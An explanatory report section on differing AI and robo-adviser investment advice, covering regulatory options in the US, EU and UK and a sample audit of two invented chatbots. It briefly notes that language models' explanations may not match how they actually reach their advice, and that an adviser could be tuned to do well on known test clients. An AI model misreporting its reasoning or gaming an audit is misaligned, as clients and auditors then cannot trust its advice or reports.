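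## Should advisers be made to agree, or to explain why they differ?

Robo-advisers recommend anything from 14 to 100 percent in shares to the same moderate investor. A regulator could impose common standards, leave the choice to clients, or make each provider publish the assumptions behind its advice.

### Common standards

The researchers who sent three invented investors to 53 robo-advisers urged the industry to develop standards faster so that clients would trust it more. They left open whether companies should agree on a code of practice or legislators should impose one. Swarn Chatterjee, who helped compare the seven free chatbots, told Peat, "Ideally, all the advice would be similar, but it's different." Chatterjee also pointed out that two people of the same age and income can have completely different goals, so the ideal presumably applies only to clients who want similar things.

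The argument for standards is that Nora's retirement shouldn't depend on which app she happened to download. This argument is strongest when advisers differ because of chance or error, since nobody chose those differences and no client benefits from them.

But a standard strict enough to make all advice similar would have to settle questions of value. Nora scored 8 for willingness to take risk and 4 for capacity, and the three formulas for combining them gave 4, 5.2 and 6. To get the same result from every adviser, a regulator would have to pick one formula for the whole country. If it picked the most cautious formula, a client who understood the risk and wanted to take it could no longer find an adviser that would recommend it.

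Uniform advice would also spread mistakes. If the required formula ignored debt, every adviser would ignore it, and an auditor comparing their advice would see no discrepancy to investigate. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US Congress who wrote to the SEC about AI trading, warn that AI agents with similar training data or preferences may all trade in the same direction, which could make a crisis worse. A rule that required similar advice would increase that risk.

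Narrower standards avoid most of these problems. A regulator could treat advice to buy shares before paying off a credit card at 20 percent interest as an error, because no reasonable set of values would justify it. It could also require every provider to deduct fees from its growth projections. In BETTER FINANCE's 2022 test, only some services did so, which made their projections hard to compare. Under both rules, advisers could still differ on how much risk Nora should take.

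### Variety and choice

Ross and Lo point out that reasonable advisers disagree about the right portfolio, and on this view clients should expect a range of advice. SIFMA (2023), a trade body for American securities firms, went further and described preserving investors' choice of products and services as the primary objective of Regulation Best Interest, the main US rule on brokers' recommendations. It was opposing a proposal by state regulators and was not discussing AI, and its members sell many of those products and services.

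Variety among advisers helps Nora only if she can see it. She can compare fees before she signs up. In the comparison of 53 robo-advisers, those without human advisers charged an average of 0.34 percent a year in the United States and 0.90 percent in Germany. But she usually learns the recommended equity share only after completing the questionnaire, and the share recommended to the moderate investor had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than a safe investment, holding 23 points more in shares raises her expected return by 0.23 × 5 = 1.15 points a year. That is about twice the fee gap between the two countries, but it comes with much more risk.

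Shopping around can also undo the protection that advice should give. Suppose Nora asks five robo-advisers and follows the riskiest recommendation. If the recommendations follow a bell curve centered on the moderate investor's average of 56 percent, the highest of the five will typically be about 80 percent. That may suit her if she wanted growth, but if she was only drawn to the largest projected balance, she has ended up with an aggressive portfolio even though every adviser classed her as moderate.

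Many clients are badly placed to compare advice. In the J.D. Power survey that Michigan Public describes, the largest group of people using AI for financial advice were "overextended", meaning they were slightly over budget and had some debt. In the same article, financial planner Danielle Harrison asked an AI model how to structure her business. It confidently recommended one type of company, then switched to another as she gave it more information. Harrison knew enough to keep questioning it, but a client without her background might have accepted the first answer.

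### Disclosure

A third approach is to leave the advice unchanged and require providers to explain it. The SEC's staff took this approach with robo-advisers, telling the companies to be very clear about how their algorithms recommend portfolios and to consider whether their questionnaires ask for enough information (InvestmentNews, *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance*, 2017). Nandi and colleagues want suitability assessments to include how much the recommendation would change if the client answered the questions again, though they do not claim that current law requires this.

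For Nora, a useful disclosure could be very short. With invented figures, it might read:

- We recommend 60 percent in shares. If you had chosen the next more cautious answer about risk, we would have recommended 40 percent.
- We expect shares to earn 5 percentage points a year more than a safe investment.
- If share prices fell by 40 percent, you would lose about $24,000.
- We earn $120 a year from the funds on this list.

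Providers could also publish what they would recommend under a shared reference forecast, while using their own forecasts for real advice. The two robo-advisers put 61 and 48 percent of Nora's money in shares. If they differ only in how much they expect share prices to swing, a shared volatility estimate of 18 percent would bring both to 54 percent. If the second is instead aiming for less risk, the same estimate would give 54 and 42 percent. Nora would then know whether the difference came from their market forecasts or from how much risk they think she should take.

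However, clients may not read any of this. Labels can fail even when they are in front of the client. In the experiment with sponsored books, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbots' influence. Disclosures can also say very little, and a general warning about AI does not help Nora choose between two portfolios. *RIAs flag AI risk in Form ADV more often than they admit* (Green, 2026) describes a study of 388 of the brochures that American investment advisers have to file. The study found that 23.7 percent disclosed the use of AI and 27.6 percent warned about its risks, so at least 15 firms must have given a warning without disclosing any use. The researchers caution that the figures depend on how one counts.

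An AI system could summarize the disclosures for Nora. Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's investment management division, has discussed how firms might use AI in disclosure, according to MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026). But the system would determine which differences to mention, so she would be relying on another adviser with its own defaults.

Disclosure can still work if few clients read it, as long as researchers, journalists and rival companies do. They need every provider to report the same items in the same form, and they need to check what is reported, especially for language models, whose explanations may not match how they actually produce their advice. The best policy therefore probably combines firm standards for arithmetic and reporting, room for different value judgments, and independent tests of what providers disclose.

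### What the law requires in late 2026

American law comes closest to the disclosure approach. Robo-advisers are registered investment advisers, so they are fiduciaries and must act in the client's interest. According to Willkie's *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* (2017), that duty includes disclosing all material facts fully and fairly and taking reasonable care not to mislead clients. Brokers have a separate duty under Regulation Best Interest to act in an ordinary customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and not to put their own interest first.

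The SEC's February 2017 guidance on robo-advisers offered suggestions about disclosure, suitability and compliance but made no new rules. A&O Shearman's *US Securities and Exchange Commission Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin* (2017) notes that under the guidance, advisers can meet their obligations in a variety of ways. Robo-advisers are therefore free under the guidance to give Nora different advice. The SEC also inspects firms, and InvestmentNews' *SEC 2026 regulatory focus* (2025) reports that the agency's inspection priorities for 2026 include fiduciary standards and AI.

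In 2023 the SEC proposed going further. Its rules would have addressed brokers and advisers who use AI or similar technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). Business groups asked the SEC to drop the proposal, calling it "unnecessary, inadequately reasoned, and fatally flawed" in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trades Letter to SEC on Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*.

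The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Under the SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), any future rule on the subject must start with a new proposal. Advisers still have their older duties, including those at issue in the cases against SoFi and the Schwab companies. The withdrawn proposal concerned conflicts of interest, so honest advisers could still have disagreed even if the SEC had adopted it.

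Foster and Sherman want the SEC to return to the issue, but its chairman seems unlikely to favor strict new rules. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) warned that the agency can suffocate innovation when it is "too inclined to treat novelty as inherently suspect".

European Union law goes further in requiring firms to explain individual recommendations. A firm that advises an ordinary client must give her a report on how the advice suits her goals, circumstances, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. ESMA's suitability guidelines also expect firms to collect reliable information and check it for consistency. Neither the law nor the guidelines require the firm to tell her what a competitor would have recommended, or how close she was to getting a different portfolio.

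Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates investment advice, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. A firm can meet this duty with a portfolio that differs from its rivals'.

### Does the law cover a general chatbot?

A bank or broker that builds an assistant on another company's model keeps its duties as a regulated firm. It is much less clear what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google owes Nora when she asks a general chatbot how to invest.

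In the United States, the answer depends on who counts as an investment adviser. Carroll's *Observations on Judicial Approaches to Discerning Investment Adviser Status* examines how courts have interpreted the definition in the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The definition covers anyone in the business of giving paid advice about securities, which include shares, bonds and funds.

A chatbot's provider fits parts of this definition. It earns money from subscriptions or advertising, and a reply telling Nora to buy a particular fund is advice about a security. But investing is only one of many subjects the chatbot handles, so the provider can argue that it isn't in the business of giving such advice.

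The Act also excludes genuine publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to investment newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. The exclusion fits a chatbot poorly because its reply to Nora depends on her age, income and savings.

US officials have not settled when AI advisers must register. Daly's list of possible regulatory questions in February 2026 included whether an AI model would need to register as an investment adviser, according to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*. In June, Foster and Sherman asked the SEC when an AI agent or its developer would have to register. They wrote that AI firms have so far "operated largely outside the securities regulatory framework".

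Their letter also describes how some brokers now let customers connect an outside AI agent to a trading account, while stating that they do not supervise or audit the agent or guarantee that its output is suitable. If Nora's agent buys an unsuitable fund, the broker can say it never recommended the fund, and the developer can say it isn't a registered adviser.

In the European Union, the suitability rules cover personal recommendations about particular investments, but not general advice about a type of investment. A chatbot that told Nora to hold 60 percent in shares would therefore probably fall outside the rules, while one that named a fund for her would come much closer to regulated advice. Under British law, too, regulated advice must be about a particular investment. This distinction is awkward for clients, because the percentage Nora holds in shares usually matters more to her retirement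 than which of two similar funds she buys.

### A one-page audit report

Anyone who can use a chatbot can test it, whether or not its provider is legally an adviser. A report on the test should give enough detail for someone else to repeat it and show how widely the results apply.

*Same Person, Different Advice* is a good model for the record-keeping. Nandi and colleagues listed the exact name of each model, the test dates and the prompts, and released every reply. They reported that four of 77,014 replies were unreadable. They also released a run of 7,182 requests that they had excluded because a mistake showed the clients' risk ratings one point too high. They acknowledge that they used an intermediary service and did not record which company's servers ran each model.

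They also state which claims their data can support. For example, they measured how much the advice changed, but not whether clients suffered harm.

The page below applies the same approach to Alder and Birch, two invented chatbots.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do Alder and Birch recommend different equity shares to the same clients? |
| Profiles | 300 invented clients without debts, each with a risk rating from 0 to 10, and 100 messages written by ordinary people |
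| Versions and dates | Alder 3.1 and Birch 7, 2–4 November 2026, with memory and web search off |
| Repeats | Five answers to each prompt. Standard deviation between answers: 3 points for the profiles, 6 for the messages |
| Refusals | Alder declined to advise 30 clients who needed their money within two years. Birch advised all 300. Eight replies were unreadable |
| Assumed returns | The prompt put the excess return on shares at 5 percent and volatility at 18 percent. With an excess return of 3 percent, Alder's average equity share fell from 45 to 27 percent and Birch's from 55 to 53 (100 profiles) |
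| Fitted rule, Alder | 45 + 8 × (rating − 5) − 0.5 × (age − 45), for the 270 clients both advised |
| Fitted rule, Birch | 55 + 6 × (rating − 5) − 0.5 × (age − 45), for the same clients |
| Added debt of $80,000 | No change for Alder, 12 points less in shares for Birch (100 profiles) |
| Provider revenue | Alder: subscriptions. Birch: subscriptions, plus fees on its parent company's share funds, which make up 60 percent of the funds Birch names |
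| Claims the data cannot support | That either portfolio is right for a client; that Birch recommends more shares because its parent earns from them; that the results apply to later versions or to the apps with memory on |

Under the fitted rules, the two advisers differ most over cautious clients. If Nora, who is 45, rates herself 5, Alder recommends 45 percent in shares and Birch 55. For a client of her age with a rating of 2, the figures are 21 and 37 percent, and with a rating of 8 they are 69 and 73. Birch is the riskier adviser on average, but the gap is four times as large for the cautious client as for the bold one.

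Now suppose Nora has $80,000 of debt. According to the table, Alder still recommends 45 percent and Birch now recommends 43. Anyone who compared only these two numbers would think the advisers agree, even though Alder doesn't take her debt into account.

The line on assumed returns shows how far to interpret the rules. Alder cut its equity share in proportion to the forecast, so an auditor can calculate its implied risk aversion, which is about 3.4 for a client like Nora without debts. Birch hardly changed its share, so the auditor should not calculate a risk aversion for it.

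### Who could run it, and at what cost

The invented audit takes 6,000 requests: 3,000 for the main profiles and 1,000 each for the messages, the second forecast and the added debt. Nandi and colleagues paid about $98 for the 47,264 requests in their main audit and its checks. At that price, 6,000 requests would cost about $12. But their models replied with a single number, and full written answers or web searches can cost many times more.

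Labor would cost far more than the requests, because somebody has to write the profiles, check the replies and fit the rules. If that took an analyst two weeks at $60 an hour, it would cost $4,800, though later runs would be much cheaper because the software could reuse the prompts. Robo-advisers take more work to audit, since the auditor often has to fill in the questionnaires by hand. At 20 minutes each, the 159 questionnaires in the comparison of 53 services would take 53 hours.

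Independent researchers and consumer organizations can afford this. In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, money experts at Which?, a British consumer organization, reviewed and rated every chatbot response to questions on subjects such as pensions, debt and investing. Adding a similar review to the audit would catch errors that don't show up in an average equity share, such as a wrong tax limit.

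Outsiders will find the line on revenue the hardest to fill in. They can read a company's public statements and see which firms advertise, but they can't see its contracts. The SEC can demand records from registered advisers and brokers, so it could fill in that line for a bank's assistant. It's unclear whether the SEC could do the same for a general chatbot, because the provider's legal status is unclear.

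A provider could run the audit more cheaply than anyone else, but it could also adjust its adviser to do well on a known set of clients without improving the advice real people get. Nandi and colleagues foresaw this and released their method without a fixed set of test clients. A regulator could make each provider publish the page with each new version of its adviser, and pay an independent auditor to repeat part of the test with clients the provider has never seen.
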